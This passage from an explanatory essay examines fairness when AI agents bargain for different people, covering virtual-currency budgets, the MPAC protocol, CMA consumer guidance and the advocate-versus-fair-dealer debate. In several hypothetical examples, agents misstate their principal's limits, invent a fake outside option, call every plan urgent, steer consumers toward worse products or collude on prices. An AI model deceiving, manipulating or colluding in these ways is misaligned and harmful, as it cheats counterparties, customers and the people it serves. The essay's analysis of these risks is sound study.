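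The method was less successful in a more complex game of gathering, trading and building. Equality ranged from 0.875 to 0.922, depending on the size of the penalty, compared with 0.917 for a fixed share. One setting raised the total from 180.7 to 306.4, but the other two lowered it. Results varied widely between runs.

### Equal rewards and equal gains

These experiments compare the agents' rewards or, in the Coin Game, the rewards of the agents and the platform. Equal rewards are fair to the principals only if each agent's reward reflects how much its principal gains, measured on the same scale for every agent. The agents in Project Swap often misjudged which books their principals preferred. Two such agents could each get the book they ranked highest, and so have equal rewards, while only one of their principals got a book they wanted.

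Zimmer and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define fairness over users, and one agent can serve several users, so their framework could in principle use the principals' own payoffs. Their experiments are narrower. In the traffic test, for example, fairness means short waits at every junction, but a driver who crosses all nine could still be worse off than one who crosses two. Their method also assumes that each user's result depends on a single agent, and they leave other cases for future work. When Ana's agent negotiates with Ben's, both people's results depend on both agents.

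Someone also has to train all the agents together. That is realistic for a city's traffic lights, or for a developer whose model serves both sides of a market, but much less so when Ana's and Ben's agents come from competing companies. Even if both companies agreed to use a fair score, Ana could do better by switching to a tougher agent from a third company.

### Equal budgets

Market operators can give agents equal bargaining power without changing the agents' aims. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents can use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction. The resulting division should be envy-free if leftover currency counts as part of each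 user's share.

The currency also lets agents compensate one another. In one of their examples, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Similarly, Ana's agent could pay Ben's to accept T. They would keep the plan with the highest total, and Ben could use the credits to get his way in a later decision.

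Tomašev and colleagues present this as a proposal and don't report a test of it. They acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively. The pottery equipment shows how much this can matter. Give Ana and Ben 100 credits each, and suppose that the highest sealed bid wins each item. Ana's agent bids in proportion to how much she values each one. Ben's agent either does the same or predicts her bids and just beats them where it is worthwhile:

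| Item | Ana's bid | Ben's bid, simple agent | Ben's bid, abler agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 60 | 50 | 61 |
| Shelves | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Glazes | 10 | 40 | 11 |

With the simple agent, Ben gets only the glazes, worth 4 points to him, and Ana gets 9 points. With the more capable agent and the same budget, he gets the wheel and the glazes, worth 9 points to him, and has 28 credits left over, while Ana gets 3 points.

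Setting prices as in Varian's equal-budget solution would reduce this advantage, because each agent would only have to pick the best bundle it could afford. But with only two buyers, an agent could still move the prices by misstating what its principal wants.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that people may be able to exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money, under some form of regulation. If Ana could freely buy more credits, the budgets would soon stop being equal, so the rules would need to prevent this. The market would also need another way to count the preferences of people who have no agent to bid for them, or don't want one.

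An equal budget makes sense when everyone has an equal claim to what is being divided, such as a shared computing cluster to which nobody has a prior right. The folding bike belongs to its seller, so an auction can help find a buyer but can't start by giving the buyer and the seller equal claims to it.

### Mediators and coordination protocols

When the parties already own things, a neutral mediator could help them find a better deal. If it heard both sides in confidence, it could spot joint gains like those that agents missed in AgenticPay. It would still need a criterion for dividing those gains, truthful reports from both sides, and enough independence that neither side could buy its favour.

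A coordination protocol can include a role for a mediator without specifying what the mediator should decide. MPAC, the protocol by Qian and colleagues, requires or encourages agents to announce their plans before acting. A coordinating program compares the announcements and reports any overlap. The agents can then accept or dispute one another's plans, and refer disputes they can't settle to an arbiter. The coordinator checks that whoever issues a decision has the authority to make it, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter and rule in its own favour.

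In the family-holiday test, Dad's agent claimed days 2 and 3 for camping, while Mom's sought boutique lodging on day 2. They settled on boutique lodging for day 2 and camping for day 3. This compromise looks sensible, but no rule in MPAC favours it, and the protocol would carry out plan T as readily as plan E. MPAC specifies who may settle a conflict and records who did, but leaves the division of the gains to the agents, the arbiter or the people involved.

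Even without a rule for dividing gains, procedures affect who gets what. If nobody settles a conflict in time, MPAC blocks new changes to whatever the agents are arguing about. In the studio, this would keep the current timetable and help whoever prefers it. Agents also attach a priority to each plan they announce. In a test with two programmers' agents, both agreed that an urgent security fix should go first. That was reasonable, but an agent that called everything urgent might get its way too often.

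MPAC logs each decision along with who made it and what they knew at the time, which could help an auditor discover that Ben's agent gives way in nine conflicts out of ten. The auditor would also need Ben's payoffs to measure how much this harmed him.

Qian and colleagues measured MPAC's speed but not its fairness. In a single run, three agents reviewing code finished in 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another with people mediating. The protocol assumes an honest coordinator, which principals who don't trust one another may be slow to accept.

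### What consumer law requires

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which explains how existing law applies to companies that use AI agents with customers. According to the guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should test the agent, have people check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. It should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers. The guidance itself isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out.

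One of the CMA's examples is an agent that looks for the cheapest deals for a customer. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers. These disclosures help a customer judge whether the agent is loyal and thorough, but not how well it would bargain.

A companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that earn a business more but suit them less. It says an agent is likely to be unlawful if it misleads or pressures consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. It also calls for openness about AI systems' strengths and limitations, and for ways to move data between providers so that people can leave an agent that serves them badly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes similar concerns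 about divided loyalty, and others about how agents interact when negotiating or setting prices.

All this protects customers from businesses, including those that supply their agents, but it does little about a lopsided deal between two customers. If Ana's and Ben's agents are both honest, competent and loyal, the CMA's guidance gives them no reason to choose N over T.

### Disclosing quality and setting a minimum

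A regulator could go further and require suppliers to disclose how well their agents negotiate. Principals would have trouble finding this out themselves, since the price differences in Project Deal became clear only across hundreds of deals. Suppliers would need a standard set of test negotiations, with separate results for buying and selling because some models do much better in one role. The results should also show how often the agent misses a worthwhile deal or accepts a harmful one, since an agent that holds out for excellent prices may lose many sales.

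It matters who sees these results. If Ben learns that his agent is weak, he can replace it or bargain for himself, but if Ana's agent learns this during the negotiation, it has a reason to push harder. Disclosure also doesn't help people who know their agent is weak but can't afford a better one.

For them, a minimum standard may be more useful. An agent should stay within its budget and refuse any contract that leaves its principal worse off than no deal would. This is achievable, since the flagship models in Liang and Xu's negotiations never accepted a contract that lost money for either side. But the standard rules out none of the four studio plans, since even T gives Ben 1 point.

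A stricter rule could guarantee each side a quarter of the total gain, which would allow N and E but exclude T and R. Whoever enforced it would have to know both sides' true payoffs. In the bike sale, the seller would accept $35 and the buyer would pay $95, so the rule would guarantee the seller a price of at least $50. If the seller falsely claimed to need at least $60, the guaranteed price would rise to $68.75.

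A marketplace could instead provide everyone with the same agent, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. The operator then doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs, and nobody can buy a stronger model. But people would still have different instructions and outside options, and they would all depend on one supplier, whose model might be weak in a particular role.

### Loyal advocate or fair dealer?

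People disagree about whether an agent should care how the other side does. One view is that it should be a loyal advocate and leave fairness to whoever designs the market. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* argues for loyalty to a principal who is outside the conversation. Ana will tell her agent how much she wants the studio only if she trusts it not to use this against her. If it gives away her points to help a stranger, she has reason to find another agent.

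An advocate's supporters can also point out that an agent usually knows too little to be fair. The bike buyer's agent, for example, doesn't know the seller's lowest price. Suppose the two agents agree to reveal their limits and meet in the middle. If both are honest, the price is $65 and each side gains $30. If the seller's agent falsely claims a limit of $75, the price is $85, and the seller gains $50 while the buyer gains $10. A fair agent can therefore transfer its principal's gains to a less scrupulous opponent.

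The opposing view is that loyalty is harmless only where something else ensures fairness. A lawyer can argue for one side because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides. When agents haggled over the bike, there was no judge, and one side's agent could be much weaker than the other's. If fairness is left to the design of a market like that, nobody ensures it. A developer that supplies both agents already influences how they divide the gains, whether or not it means to.

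Tomašev and colleagues think fairness could come either from the process or from agents that dislike inequality, and that different methods may suit different uses. Existing rules let an agent favour its principal but limit how it can treat others. A shop's agent can ask for the full price, but consumer law forbids it to mislead the customer. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

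If Ana's agent invented the small studio she could rent alone, Ben would lose 3 points under the Nash criterion. A ban on deception prevents this, but it doesn't stop her agent from truthfully saying that it will accept only T.

An agent could also reasonably owe the other side a duty not to withhold a benefit that its own principal can give up without loss. When Ana and Ben split the stone equally, for example, Ana's agent should have offered Ben the unit that he could use and she couldn't. Few principals would object to this duty, though an agent that might need the stone later, or could trade it, would have a fair excuse for keeping it.

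Asking Ana's agent to accept N instead of T is different, because she would get 4 fewer points. An agent that accepted N without her consent would be deciding a moral question for her, to her disadvantage. It would be better for Ana and Ben to agree on a criterion before they know which plans are available, or to use a market that already has one. Either way, the same rule should bind both agents, so that neither principal loses by following it.

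Agents that consider the other side's interests can also harm people outside the negotiation. The CMA's companion paper warns that pricing agents used by different businesses might weaken competition as they interact. If two sellers' agents each protected the other seller's profits, they would be treating each other's principals very fairly, but the sellers' customers would pay higher prices.
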